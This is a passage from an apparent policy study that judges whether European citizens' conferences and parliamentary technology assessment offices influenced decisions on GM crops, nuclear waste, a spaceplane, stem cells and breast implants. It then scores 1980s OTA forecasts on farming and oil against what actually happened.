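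Britain held its first conference earlier than most, in November 1994, before genetically modified crops became a big public issue. The 16-member panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. They questioned experts from industry, government advisory bodies and Greenpeace about plant biotechnology, then wrote an eight-page summary without outside help.

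Times Higher Education reported that Tom Blundell, the head of the research council for biology, congratulated the panel and said the council would take its findings into account when it discussed funding. Blundell had power over research grants, but not over which crops farmers could grow or shops could sell. The government had not asked for the conference, and critics wondered whether anyone had a duty to pay attention to it. Modified tomato purée went on sale in British supermarkets in 1996. The supermarkets turned against modified ingredients about three years later, when their customers did. The claim that the panel changed deployment is "not shown".

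The first American conference, on telecommunications and democracy, had even less chance of affecting a decision. The Loka Institute, a small organisation founded by the OTA critic Richard Sclove, held it near Boston in April 1997. Congress had already made the main decision of the period in February 1996, when it passed its biggest telecommunications law in six decades. With OTA gone, Congress also had no office responsible for using such a report. The American case is therefore also classed as "not shown".

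### France decides, then consults

The French conference of June 1998 was much closer to a real decision. The dispute was over maize that the Swiss company Novartis had modified to resist insects and a weedkiller. In 1996 France was the only EU country to vote to allow it on the market, and the European Commission approved it that December. In February 1997 the French government unexpectedly allowed people to import and eat the maize but not to grow it in France. Almost everyone thought this incoherent, and the head of the government's expert committee resigned.

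A new left-green government announced its own policy in November 1997. It would let farmers grow the maize, but it would approve no other modified plants until it had held a public debate based on the Danish model and studies had shown that the plants were safe for the environment. Campaign groups complained that the government was consulting the public about a decision it had already taken.

The government gave the job to OPECST, the French parliamentary office, whose members feared that the conference would be manipulated. They put seven academics on the steering committee and no representatives of industry or campaign groups. A market research company recruited the panel. The organisers had six months instead of the usual year, and the conference took place during the football World Cup, which France was hosting. Several environmental groups refused to take part.

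The panel questioned 27 experts, spent 20 hours writing overnight and reached a verdict that many observers called "yes, but". It accepted modified crops in principle, but asked for clear labelling, new liability laws and a place for citizens in the regulatory system. It also wanted a ban on using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers, which engineers insert to identify the plants they have successfully modified. Some members wanted a moratorium until the government had met the panel's conditions.

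On 30 July the government approved two more kinds of modified maize. It imposed a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that could cross with other species. It rejected the ban on antibiotic resistance genes and promised to judge them case by case.

The Prime Minister's office said that it had based this position on the parliamentary office's work, which included the conference. The claim that the panel contributed to the July decisions therefore meets the tests of timing, addressee and, narrowly, trace, but it fails the counterfactual test. Marris and Joly found that the July policy was essentially the policy of the previous November, and officials told them that the panel had backed up what the government already wanted. The panel asked for one specific technical ban and did not get it. The claim is rated "plausible", but the panel probably did no more than strengthen the position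 of ministers who already favoured restrictions over that of colleagues who did not.

The delay before the conference may have mattered more than the panel's advice. Several modified crops had European approval but could not go on sale anywhere in the EU until France, which had first put them forward, completed the paperwork. The French government's promise to wait for the public debate gave it a respectable reason to keep these crops off the whole European market for months. It might well have found another reason, because the Greens were in the coalition and the issue was politically dangerous. But the promise linked the restriction to the conference in writing, so the claim that the conference delayed these crops is also "plausible". The promise was political, not legal, so the government could have broken it.

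### Austria avoids an argument

In Austria, a consensus conference in 2003 was one of 40 projects that a government advisory council on research had launched to improve the image of science and technology. The public relations agency that ran it had no experience of the method and wanted to gain some because it expected a market for such conferences. Seifert, who interviewed the organisers, reports that they considered nuclear energy, traffic and stem cells as topics but rejected them as too controversial. They chose genetic data, on which Austria had no public debate or pending decision.

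Of 4,000 people invited, 105 applied, or fewer than 3 per cent. The organisers chose 12, after correcting for a surplus of pensioners and housewives. The panel recommended psychological counselling for patients who receive a grave diagnosis, along with the highest standards of data protection. A delegation handed the recommendations to the chairman of parliament.

The Austrian parliament never discussed the recommendations. Seifert searched its records and found two mentions of the conference, one of the ceremony at which the chairman received the recommendations and one in a list of what the publicity campaign had paid for. Apart from the state broadcaster's coverage, about five articles on the conference appeared in the daily papers. The Austrian case is "not shown" on any reading of the evidence, and the conference almost certainly changed nothing that Austria built, bought or allowed.

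### Does the political system explain the difference?

Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They looked at how each conference came about, how legitimate it seemed, and how it affected policy and public debate. They attribute the differences to whom each political system lets in. They call Denmark "actively inclusive" because the state seeks out citizens and groups and brings them into policymaking, so it uses lay panels to integrate different views. They call France "exclusive" because the state keeps most groups at a distance, and it uses a panel to manage a problem. The United States is "passively inclusive" because anyone may organise and lobby but the state doesn't seek them out, so panels there become another form of advocacy.

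This fits much of the evidence. The French government started the conference to deal with a political difficulty, and the organisers kept the campaign groups out. Sclove's institute had to create its own conference and then look for an audience. Austria was not in the comparison, but it resembles France more than Denmark. Its main parties, employers and unions have traditionally settled policy among themselves in private.

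The theory explains what a conference is for better than it explains whether one changes a decision. The clearest evidence of influence comes from the French conference, although the Danish ones should have the strongest record if an inclusive system were enough. The French government faced an urgent decision and had asked for the conference itself. Medicare's officials were in a similar position when they asked the National Center for Health Care Technology which treatments to pay for. The British, American and Austrian panels advised people who had no such decision to make.

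Three countries are also too few to separate the effect of the political system from the effects of their other differences. The Danish and French conferences took place at the height of Europe's dispute over genetically modified food, while the American one took place in 2002, after Americans had been eating it for years with little controversy. Organisers within the same political system can also make different choices. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two conferences held a month apart in 1998 and finds that how democratic they were depended heavily on how the organisers framed the issue at the start.

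### Should a conference be judged by its debate?

Many supporters of consensus conferences would object to judging the conferences by whether they changed laws. Horst and Irwin argue that the Danish conferences expressed a national ideal, in which ordinary people talk a question through and look for the common good. They trace this ideal to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N. F. S. Grundtvig, who thought that farmers understood practical life better than professors did. On this view, the debate is valuable even if no law follows from it.

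There is some good evidence that the debates were worth having. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a 2003 Danish conference where a lay panel questioned economists who put prices on the environment. The panel made the economists defend value judgements they normally take for granted, which they did not do very well. In France, the months of waiting for the conference pushed food retailers and research institutes to state a position on genetically modified crops, some for the first time. Both are examples of conceptual use that a conventional expert report might not have achieved.

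But informing policymakers was one of the board's two stated aims. It told its volunteers that their report would go to parliament, and most of them probably gave up their weekends hoping that someone there would read it. If the real purpose is the debate, organisers should say so in the invitations.

Judging conferences by their effect on debate also requires evidence. According to Participedia, an online reference work on public participation, not every conference has an evaluation. Steve Rayner, whom Seifert quotes, complained in 2003 that nearly all existing evaluations were done by organisers or sympathetic researchers, who looked mainly at how well people had talked to each other. A thoughtful conversation about genes among 14 strangers improves a country's debate only if it spreads beyond the participants, which did not happen in Austria.

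Public argument can change what a country deploys. Austrian protesters kept a nuclear power station from operating in the late 1970s, and in the 1990s a popular movement put mass pressure on politicians and got some of Europe's strictest rules on genetically modified crops. Hundreds of public round tables took place during the crop dispute, and Seifert found that they left no room for compromise.

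## Did Europe's parliamentary offices change what was deployed?

Protesters stopped a nuclear project in France as well as in Austria. In February 1990, Prime Minister Michel Rocard suspended the search for a burial site for the country's most dangerous nuclear waste because residents were fighting the drilling. The parliamentary office, OPECST, then helped decide what would replace the search. OPECST has as strong a claim as any parliamentary office in Europe to have influenced a major decision about a technology.

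### France and its nuclear waste

Some nuclear reactor waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. French engineers planned to bury it in deep rock, and in the late 1980s they began to investigate four areas. In *Cigéo* (2013), a magazine from Andra, the national waste agency, the Socialist deputy Christian Bataille recalls that the Atomic Energy Commission had picked the sites on technical criteria alone and ignored what residents thought. After residents demonstrated, Prime Minister Michel Rocard referred the matter to parliament.

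In 1989 OPECST appointed Bataille to study radioactive waste, and he finished his report at the end of 1990. A year later parliament passed the law of 30 December 1991, which put off any decision to bury the waste and ordered 15 years of research. Scientists were to study deep disposal in underground laboratories, long-term storage near the surface, and transmutation, which turns the longest-lived elements into shorter-lived ones. The government had to consult local politicians and residents before it chose a site for a laboratory. The 1991 law was a deployment decision, because nobody could bury the waste until parliament passed another law.

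In a later account, OPECST says that Bataille's report directly inspired the law. But by the time he finished it, protest had already stopped the drilling and made the old way of choosing sites politically unworkable, and Rocard had promised parliament a decision. The protests had not settled what to do with the waste instead, or ended the plan to bury it. The Sénat's report on the bill describes the bill's purpose as finding a final destination for the waste, with underground laboratories as one of the means. Bataille probably added a set of terms on which the search could start again.

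Britain's government gave up four possible sites for less dangerous waste in 1987, also after protests, but did not adopt a policy of looking for volunteer communities until 2008. Protest alone may therefore be slow to produce a new procedure. The comparison is rough and the evidence is weak, because this is one country with a different kind of waste.

The French claim does well on the other checks. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1991), the official record of its debates, records deputies discussing the bill on 25 June 1991, six months after Bataille finished. The trace is unusually direct because Bataille himself helped steer the bill through parliament. That December, Bataille and Revol (1991) reported for the joint committee that had to settle the two chambers' remaining differences, in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*.

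The account of what would have happened without Bataille's report relies mostly on statements by OPECST and Bataille. Another legislator who faced the same crowds might also have proposed delay and consultation. The claim that the report influenced the terms of the 1991 law is therefore "plausible". If an earlier government draft turned up without the three lines of research, the rating would rise to "well supported".

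### When the assessor also makes the law

Bataille could write his conclusions into a bill, whereas OTA's analysts had to persuade a committee to act. After the bill passed, the government appointed him as a mediator to help apply the law, and a new government confirmed him in the post in 1993, according to EPTA's *Management of high activity nuclear wastes*. His task was to find places willing to host a laboratory. Earlier, the engineers had simply chosen the sites. The government approved one laboratory, in clay at Bure in eastern France. In 2000, protesters stopped the search for a second site, in granite.

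Bataille's double role makes it harder to say what the assessment itself contributed. The evidence shows that a member of parliament who had spent a year on a subject influenced a law about it, which specialist members often do without an assessment office. OPECST gave him a mandate and a reason to travel and listen. According to OPECST's own entry in EPTA's database, the study let the people concerned speak freely and put forward ways to restart the research calmly, but a good committee chairman might have done the same.

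The arrangement also left Bataille reviewing a policy he had helped to make. He wrote further reports on nuclear waste for OPECST in the 1990s, in 2005 and in 2014. The 1991 law provided an outside check by setting up an independent commission of scientists to report on the research each year, but Bataille, the law's author, still did most of the parliamentary assessment of it.

An office run by politicians has one clear advantage in that it can study subjects that neutral offices avoid. Parotte, a political scientist at the University of Liège, found that most parliamentary assessors refuse to study nuclear power because they consider it too controversial for an independent scientific assessment. OPECST had carried out 33 of the 54 nuclear projects that the assessment community had recorded. The German office would find that record almost impossible to match because it needs every party's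 agreement before it starts a study.

Parliament chose deep disposal later, in a separate decision. In 2005, a few months before the research period ended, Bataille and Birraux concluded for OPECST that the results confirmed all three methods were valid. In June 2006 parliament made deep disposal the long-term solution for waste that cannot safely stay near the surface, while research on transmutation continued. Birraux, who was also a deputy, later described the change from the 1991 law to the 2006 law as a move from research to carrying out projects on an industrial scale.

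OPECST's report came in time and went to the leaders of four party groups in the National Assembly, who had asked for it. But the 1991 law already required parliament to return to the subject by 2006, and parliament also had 15 years of research results, the scientific commission's reports and a national public debate to go on. Bataille and Birraux had endorsed three methods, so their report does not explain why parliament gave one of them the main role. The claim that OPECST caused the choice is "not shown". It would be "plausible" if the government's bill referred to the 2005 report.

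The 2006 law also requires the government to send each national waste plan to parliament for OPECST to review (Bataille and Namy, 2014, *L'évaluation du plan national de gestion des matières et des déchets radioactifs*). This formal role is weak, since ministers do not have to follow OPECST's advice. OPECST has continued these reviews up to the fifth plan. France has still not buried any of this waste. Andra applied in January 2023 for permission to build the repository near Bure.

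### Germany gives up a spaceplane

The best-documented case in Europe is Sänger, a proposed reusable spaceplane in which a large aircraft would take off from a runway and carry a smaller craft to the edge of space. In the late 1980s the West German government began to fund research on hypersonic flight, and most of the money went towards Sänger. In 1991 the Bundestag's research committee asked its new assessment office, TAB, how the programme should continue.

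TAB's analysts studied whether the Sänger spaceplane would work, who would want to use it and what effects it might have. They concluded that the programme made sense only if Germany intended to expand its space activities as a whole, and they set out three options. Option III was to do less work on Sänger, compare it systematically with other reusable launchers and cooperate more with other countries.

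In January 1993 the committee unanimously recommended option III, and in March the full Bundestag approved it. In December 1996 the government told the committee's members that it had been restructuring the programme since 1993 in line with parliament's decision and TAB's findings, and that it had cut back the work on Sänger. TAB, an interested party, supplied this account for the Europäische Akademie's book, but anyone can look up the votes and replies it refers to. The account describes an almost pure case of instrumental use, in which parliament picked one of the assessor's options and the ministry later reported back on it.

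It is unclear whether Sänger would have survived without the study. Reunification had heavily strained the German budget since 1990, and TAB itself mentions the project's immense cost. Similar projects failed elsewhere. Britain stopped funding its HOTOL spaceplane in the late 1980s, and the European Space Agency gave up its small shuttle, Hermes, in 1992. TAB may have had more effect on what replaced Sänger than on its decline, because a government that only wanted to save money could have cancelled the programme without comparing other launchers. The claim that TAB's study changed the programme is "plausible".

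A second German case concerns electricity from underground heat. TAB reported on the prospects for geothermal power in 2003. The governing Social Democrats and Greens used the results to write a motion, which the Bundestag considered together with a new bill on renewable energy. In that debate, according to Ganzevles and van Est, members took up central parts of TAB's analysis of government support. Germany already guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price, and the bill, which became law in 2004, raised it for small geothermal plants from about 9 cents a kilowatt-hour to 15.

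The higher price was a clear incentive to build geothermal plants, and the motion is some evidence of the office's influence. But the same coalition had introduced the geothermal price in 2000 and wanted to expand renewable energy generally, so it might well have raised the price anyway. This claim is also "plausible".

### What TAB says about its own influence

TAB's staff are modest about results like these. One told researchers for Ganzevles and van Est that "there aren't any impacts like an earthquake", and that a new bill does not simply follow from a report. Grunwald (2026), who heads the office, writes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that the Bundestag occasionally uses a study directly for a decision, but that most of the office's 200 or more reports have had a more indirect effect.

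Even the direct effects that Grunwald lists are mostly not deployment decisions. After a study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to promote research into whether very small particles could harm health. This did not change which nanomaterials companies could sell. Grunwald also says that a study of long power cuts led to a critical review of civil protection and to measures to protect the public. Those measures may well have included equipment purchases, but Grunwald does not name any, so the claim cannot be checked.

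Grunwald's boldest claim is about a TAB study of the effects of the yearly switch to summer time. Christian Democrats passed the study to their allies in the European Parliament, where, Grunwald writes, it "led to the abolition" of summer time in 2019, subject to an agreement among the member states on a common schedule. The member states did not reach one, so people kept changing their clocks. The Parliament's vote also had a more obvious cause. The European Commission had proposed a law to end the switch after a public consultation in 2018 drew about 4.6 million replies, 84 per cent of them in favour of ending it. Grunwald's claim that the TAB study led to the abolition is therefore "not shown".

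Some of TAB's influence may be invisible because its advice was sometimes to do nothing, and a law that parliament doesn't pass leaves few documents. In 2002 TAB reported that online shopping was growing much more slowly than people had expected during the boom of 1998 to 2000, and that its harmful effects did not require urgent new policy. Eight committees considered the report, and in September 2003 the Bundestag decided not to take up the subject again. The report may have prevented a premature law, but nobody has shown that one was likely.

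TAB's choice of subjects also limits what it can affect. About every 18 months, the committees and party groups submit 40 to 50 requests, and TAB has room for about 12. The parties must choose the final list by consensus. This protects the minority's requests and gives every party some reason to trust the results, but Ganzevles and van Est note that it may keep the most contentious subjects off the list. Deployment decisions are often closest on those subjects.

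### Switzerland legislates on stem cells

TA-SWISS tried to solve the problem of timing by publishing before it had finished its study. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of tissue, and scientists hoped to use them against diseases such as diabetes, but obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old. Swiss lawmakers had written strict laws on embryos with fertility treatment in mind and had not foreseen this research. In April 2002 TA-SWISS issued an interim report on the gaps and contradictions in the law, as Swissinfo's *Stem cell report reveals legal maze* (2002) describes. The final version followed in 2003, according to the record of TA-SWISS's *Human stem cells (Final report)* (2003).

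The interim report came out just in time for the public consultation on a draft law, which the government began in May 2002. The government then sent a bill to parliament. It was in a hurry, Vincent Landon reported for Swissinfo, because clinics had to destroy their stored embryos from before 2000 by the end of 2003, and it wanted the legal position clear before then. Parliament passed the Stem Cell Research Act on 19 December 2003, and the act came into force on 1 March 2005, according to the Federal Office of Public Health.

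The Act let scientists take stem cells from embryos up to seven days old that were left over from fertility treatment. It banned therapeutic cloning (creating a cloned embryo as a source of cells) and trade in embryos. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and 66.4 per cent of voters backed the law, according to CORDIS's *Swiss say yes to stem cell research*.

The timing and the addressee are right, but the news coverage of the bill cites TA-SWISS only once, on the size of the future market for stem cells, which doesn't explain why the law set the limits it did. The pressure to legislate had also started elsewhere. In 2001 the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's research, approved a project in Geneva that used human embryonic stem cells. It took legal advice first and asked for the law to be made clearer, as CORDIS's *Swiss to use embryonic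 stem cells in research* reports.

The Scientist's *Swiss Vote in Favor of Stem Cell Research* attributes Switzerland's ban on therapeutic cloning to fierce opposition, which forced supporters to drop a clause allowing it. Landon's account differs somewhat, because in it the government's own bill already stopped scientists from creating embryos for research. On either account, the limits came from politicians' judgements about what voters would accept. TA-SWISS has not been shown to have influenced the law.

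There is better evidence of influence for TA-SWISS's citizens' forums, which follow the Danish model of the consensus conference. One forum discussed transplant medicine in November 2000, and the government cited it when presenting its transplant bill to parliament the following year. The claim that the forum influenced the law is only just "plausible", since Swiss voters had made the federal government responsible for transplants in 1999 and a law was coming in any case.

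In June 1999, an earlier forum proposed a moratorium on genetically modified organisms. Some members of parliament cited the proposal during debates on a gene technology law. The farmers' organisation then called for its own moratorium without mentioning the forum. Its version would still have allowed scientific field trials. The organisation's representative in parliament privately admitted that the idea had come from the forum's report, according to TA-SWISS's account in the Europäische Akademie's book.

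Parliament rejected the moratorium, but in 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing modified crops, which parliament has extended ever since. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups had campaigned for the ban, and many Swiss people disliked modified food before the forum met. The forum's influence on the 2005 ban is "not shown". But the private admission suggests that a politician who takes an idea from a citizens' panel may prefer to present it as the farmers' idea.

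### The Netherlands pauses cloning

The birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, caused an outcry when scientists announced it in February 1997. The Dutch parliament asked for a public debate on cloning and for a ban on cloning experiments until the debate was over. The health minister gave the Rathenau Institute the job of organising it.

The institute began with a hearing in March 1998, at which current and former members of parliament questioned scientists, companies and pressure groups. It then held expert meetings, set up a lay panel with its own budget and surveyed 1,000 people. Early in this work, a majority in parliament decided that the government should not approve any animal cloning experiments until the debate had ended.

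That was a restriction on a technology, and parliament explicitly tied it to the institute's project, much as the French government tied modified crops to its citizens' conference in the same year. The project plausibly delayed cloning experiments, but only because a debate was being held, since it had no findings yet. Parliament might also have imposed a pause without the institute because people were so alarmed. The institute itself says that the debate gave politicians a list of issues and arguments to discuss rather than ready-made policies.

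From 2008 the institute also organised expert meetings for the Dutch Senate, the upper house of parliament, on subjects that included a national electronic patient record. A government bill would have required doctors and hospitals to join a network that let them see each other's records. The Senate unanimously rejected the bill in April 2011. Health organisations later took over the network and ran it on a voluntary basis.

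The Senate had the power to decide and had asked for the institute's help. But hundreds of thousands of people had formally objected to having their records in the system, and many doctors and privacy campaigners opposed it. The claim is "not shown" without a passage in the Senate's papers that relies on the expert meeting. The Senate's debate would be a good place to look, because members of an upper house that can only accept or reject a bill usually explain their reasons at length.

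The Rathenau Institute's clearest success concerned reporting on biotechnology rather than its deployment. In October 2003 the institute wrote to parliament to recommend a report every two years on biotechnology trends that raised moral questions. The institute says the letter played an important part in the debate. A junior minister agreed to the idea but gave the work to existing expert committees, whereas the institute had wanted the public and outside organisations to take part.

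### Britain and the European Parliament

Britain's parliamentary office, POST, mostly writes neutral briefings, which are almost impossible to connect with particular decisions. In an unusual experiment in 2002, POST and the Hansard Society, a charity that studies parliament, ran an online forum for a committee of both houses that was examining a draft law on broadcasting and telecommunications. Over a month, 136 people posted 222 messages. The committee put some of the issues they raised to witnesses and referred to the forum 22 times in its report.

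The government accepted 120 of the committee's 148 recommendations, but many of them covered matters raised both online and in the ordinary evidence, and POST concedes that the effects are "difficult to disentangle". The references show that the committee read the forum, but they do not connect it to any rule about what companies could build or broadcast, so an effect on deployment is "not shown". For POST, the record supports only an influence on what members know and discuss.

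The European Parliament's office, STOA, has a stronger claim to have changed what was deployed. Two groups of women who had become ill after receiving silicone breast implants petitioned the Parliament for a ban. The Petitions Committee asked STOA for a study, and STOA hired a team from the national school of public health in Madrid. The team searched the medical literature, interviewed 30 patients and sent questionnaires to surgeons, manufacturers, governments and others.

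The study, published in June 2000, set out three options: leave the rules alone, ban the implants, or keep them on sale with better information for patients, stricter quality control and more research. It favoured the last option, based on the evidence. In June 2001 the Parliament adopted a resolution along the same lines. The European Commission followed in November with a policy paper that, according to STOA, largely reflected the study. In February 2003 the Commission moved breast implants into the highest risk class for medical devices, which meant closer checks on their design before sale.

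This did change the conditions for selling a product. The study came first, and its authors presented it to the committee in front of Commission officials. The evidence of a link is adequate, since the resolution grew out of the petition for which the committee had ordered the study. The claim is "plausible", and the main doubt is whether the change would have happened without the study. France and Britain had also asked the Commission to put implants in the higher class, and either government had more influence in Brussels than STOA. The patients' groups had started the process and would have gone on campaigning.

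STOA's own explanation of its influence is more convincing than a simple claim of credit. The study described a ban and the existing rules as two extremes, which made the middle course look natural. This helps politicians who want a compromise, but it is also a form of persuasion. The compromise did not keep every bad implant off the market. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had been filling implants with silicone meant for industrial use.

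### Who is keeping the score?

Almost all of this evidence comes from the offices themselves. Each member of the TAMI project supplied its own examples for the Europäische Akademie's book, and chose flattering ones. Outside researchers have depended on the same people. *Shaping the impact* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2003) compared the offices in several countries using questionnaires and interviews with the people in charge. Independent studies are still scarce, and Grunwald, who runs TAB, wrote the fullest recent account of its influence.

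The offices have had good reason to collect success stories. *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016) reports that around 2000 politicians began to ask for evidence that public participation was doing any good. The offices responded by trying to become more visible through short policy briefs, websites and press appearances. But visibility is easier to achieve than influence. In 2010 the Rathenau Institute counted 290 media appearances and 15 mentions in parliamentary documents and debates. An outside committee that evaluated the institute in 2006 interviewed 14 members of the lower house and mainly advised the institute to become better known.

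Despite this incentive, the offices claim few laws. In the TAMI table, the group's example of "new legislation passed" was a Danish consensus conference on the mapping of human genes, held in November 1989. The Danish Board of Technology called it "a rare but genuine example" of documented long-term impact. The group's example also identifies the conference that the board left unnamed in its claim about genetic testing.

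The lay panel in 1989 warned that employers and insurers could use genetic tests to discriminate. The board says that the conference led directly to a law on the use of health information, and that members of parliament cited it as their inspiration when they negotiated the law. This account provides the missing evidence of a link between the conference and the law, and raises the Danish claim from "not shown" to "plausible". The evidence that Denmark would not have passed the law without the conference is still weak, since Austria restricted the same uses of genetic tests without holding one.

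Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez also suggest why European offices might have less influence than OTA had. They argue that an office inside a legislature is most likely to affect decisions where power is spread among many committees, as in the U.S. Congress. In most European parliaments, the government's supporters hold the majority on each committee, so a report that the government dislikes will rarely affect decisions.

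None of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices can point to a clear case of a parliament using the office's report to force an unwilling government to change course. In France the prime minister needed a way out of a conflict, and in Germany every party on the committee agreed to scale back the Sänger spaceplane. The Dutch Senate did defeat the government over patient records, but the Rathenau Institute's part in that is unproven.

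No case in the table reaches "well supported", usually because a strong rival cause was pushing the same way.

| Case | Decision | Verdict | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, OPECST: nuclear waste report, 1990 | Delay burial and research alternatives, 1991 | Plausible | Local protest |
| France, OPECST: review of research, 2005 | Choose deep disposal, 2006 | Not shown | Fifteen years of research and a legal deadline |
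| Germany, TAB: Sänger spaceplane | Cut back and redirect the programme, 1993 | Plausible | Cost |
| Germany, TAB: geothermal power | Raise the guaranteed price, 2004 | Plausible | A government already committed to renewables |
| Germany, TAB: summer time | European Parliament's vote to end clock changes, 2019 | Not shown | The Commission's public consultation |
| Switzerland, TA-SWISS: stem cells | Allow research on surplus embryos, 2003 | Not shown | Pressure from the research funder |
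| Switzerland, TA-SWISS: transplant forum | Law on transplants, 2004 | Plausible | A constitutional change in 1999 |
| Switzerland, TA-SWISS: gene technology forum | Ban on growing modified crops, 2005 | Not shown | Campaign by farmers and consumers |
| Netherlands, Rathenau: cloning debate | Pause in animal cloning experiments | Plausible | Alarm over Dolly |
| Netherlands, Rathenau: patient records | Reject a compulsory network, 2011 | Not shown | Objections from patients and doctors |
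| Britain, POST: online forum | Rules for broadcasting and telecommunications | Not shown | The committee's other evidence |
| European Parliament, STOA: breast implants | Stricter checks before sale, 2003 | Plausible | Requests from France and Britain |
| Denmark, Board of Technology: human genes | Limits on the use of health information | Plausible | Wider concern about genetic discrimination |

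## Did the forecasts come true?

Nobody appears to have systematically scored how accurate the forecasts by OTA or Europe's parliamentary offices were and published the results. A small check is still possible because some OTA reports contain forecasts specific enough to compare with what happened.

This check covers statements in a report's summary that give a number and a date, once the date has passed. The summaries of four OTA reports on farming, oil and cars contain many such statements. That makes these reports convenient to check but not typical, since many assessments contain no dated forecasts. The outcomes in the tables below come from US government statistics. The error is the gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the outcome, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high. Where OTA gave a range, the error is measured from the end nearer the outcome.

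### Farming in 2000

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology, Public Policy, and the Changing Structure of American Agriculture* (1986) covered 150 technologies that the office expected to reach the market by 2000. It gave a "most likely" figure for each forecast below, and for harvests it also gave figures that assumed slower and faster technical progress.

| Forecast for 2000 | OTA's figure | Outcome | Error | Inside OTA's range? |
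|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of farms | 1.25 million | about 1.9 million | −34% | No range |
| Farms producing 75% of output | 50,000 | about 144,000 (2002) | −65% | No range |
| Milk per cow (pounds a year) | 24,700 | 18,200 | +36% | No range |
| Maize yield (bushels an acre) | 139 | 137 | +2% | No range |
| Soybean yield (bushels an acre) | 37 | 38 | −3% | No range |
| Wheat yield (bushels an acre) | 45 | 42 | +7% | No range |
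| Rice yield (bushels an acre) | 124 | 140 | −11% | No range |
| Cotton yield (pounds an acre) | 554 | 632 | −12% | No range |
| Maize harvest (billion bushels) | 9.3 | 9.9 | −6% | No, above 8.6–9.7 |
| Soybean harvest (billion bushels) | 3.2 | 2.8 | +16% | No, below 3.0–3.3 |
| Wheat harvest (billion bushels) | 3.5 | 2.2 | +57% | No, below 3.3–3.5 |

OTA forecast crop yields fairly well, expecting them to grow at about their historical rates. It did badly on milk, where it expected a new technology to speed up growth. A genetically engineered growth hormone had raised cows' milk production by 20 to 30 per cent in trials, and OTA thought regulators would approve it within three years. They approved it in November 1993, and by 2002 farmers were giving it to only about a fifth of dairy cows. OTA put past growth in milk per cow at 2.6 per cent a year. Extending that rate from 1982 would have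 given 19,500 pounds, only 7 per cent too high.

OTA also expected genetic engineering to change livestock first and crops only towards the end of the century, but crops changed first. By 2000, more than half of America's soybeans and a quarter of its maize were engineered varieties, while farmers still could not buy engineered cattle or pigs.

A good technical estimate can still lead to a bad forecast of output, as OTA's did for wheat. Its yield forecast was only 7 per cent too high, but its harvest forecast was 57 per cent too high because farmers harvested about a third less land than in 1982. OTA had warned that better technology would not by itself make American farmers competitive abroad or give them a reason to grow more. Even so, its lowest harvest forecast was far above the actual harvest.

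OTA's projection implied that the number of farms would fall by more than 3 per cent a year. Instead, the decline was slowing, and about 1.9 million farms remained in 1997, according to the Agriculture Fact Book's *American Farms*. The government's annual estimate, which allows for farms the census misses, was nearly 2.2 million for 2000 and would make OTA's error larger. An official projection from the early 1980s was 1.8 million.

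Most of the farms that survived were tiny. In 1999, 56 per cent of farms sold less than $10,000 of produce each and together produced only 2 per cent of output by value, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). OTA already had figures that help explain why such farms might last. In 1982 the average farm with sales under $20,000 lost $615 on farming, while the family earned about $20,500 elsewhere. A family with that outside income can keep its farm even if larger farms produce more cheaply.

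OTA was right that production would become more concentrated, but this happened much more slowly than it expected. USDA's *Farms by Concentration of Market Value of Agricultural Products Sold* shows that three-quarters of sales came from 232,605 farms in 1992. That number fell to about 144,000 in 2002 and about 125,000 in 2007, which was still two and a half times what OTA had projected for 2000.

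### Oil in 1985 and 2000

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made its oil forecasts soon after the 1979 Iranian revolution had caused a jump in prices. *World Petroleum Availability 1980-2000* (1980) estimated how much oil countries would produce. *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency and Synthetic Fuels* (1982) compared ways to reduce American oil imports. Synthetic fuels are liquid fuels made from coal, oil shale or plant matter. The figures below are in millions of barrels a day.

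| Quantity and year | Forecast made in | OTA's figure | Outcome | Error | Inside OTA's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil output, 1985 | 1980 | 7.2–8.5 | 10.6 | −20% | No |
| US oil output, 2000 | 1980 | 4–7 | 7.7 | −9% | No |
| US oil output, 2000 | 1982 | 7 or lower | 7.7 | −9% | No |
| Non-Communist supply, 1985 | 1980 | 45–60 | about 45 | None | Just |
| Non-Communist supply, 2000 | 1980 | 40–60 | roughly 65 | −8% | No |
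| US net oil imports, 2000 | 1982 | 4–5 "or more" | 10.4 | −52% | No upper limit |
| Fuel from coal and shale, 2000 | 1982 | 1–5 at best | almost none | Far too high | No |
| Fuel from plant matter, 2000 | 1982 | 0.1–1 | 0.1 | None | Just |

The figure for non-Communist supply in 2000 is a rough estimate, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and statisticians had stopped using the category. That miss is therefore less clear than the others. Most outcomes fell outside OTA's ranges, even though the ranges were wide.

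OTA expected output from OPEC, the group of major oil exporters, to stay close to 31 million barrels a day for the next 20 years. Output in 2000 was within about 10 per cent of that, but by 1985 it had fallen to little more than half. Scoring only the final year would therefore make the forecast look better than it was, since it would have badly misled anyone who relied on it in the meantime. OTA also thought that falling Soviet output might stop the Communist countries from exporting oil to the rest of the world by the early 1980s, but they went on exporting throughout the decade.

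Most of these errors arose because OTA misjudged how people would respond to expensive oil. High prices led drivers and factories to use less and companies to drill more, including in Alaska and the North Sea. In 1986 the price collapsed. OTA had thought it "highly likely" that world production would grow little or not at all, but it grew by more than a tenth between 1979 and 2000. The reviewers of the 1980 memorandum did not prevent the errors, though they included Shell, Exxon, the CIA and M. King Hubbert, the geologist famous for predicting the peak of American oil production.

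Cheap oil then helped raise imports in 2000 to double OTA's forecast, even though American wells produced slightly more than OTA had expected. Americans were using nearly 20 million barrels of oil a day, up from about 16 million in 1981, and synthetic fuels supplied almost none of it.

### New cars

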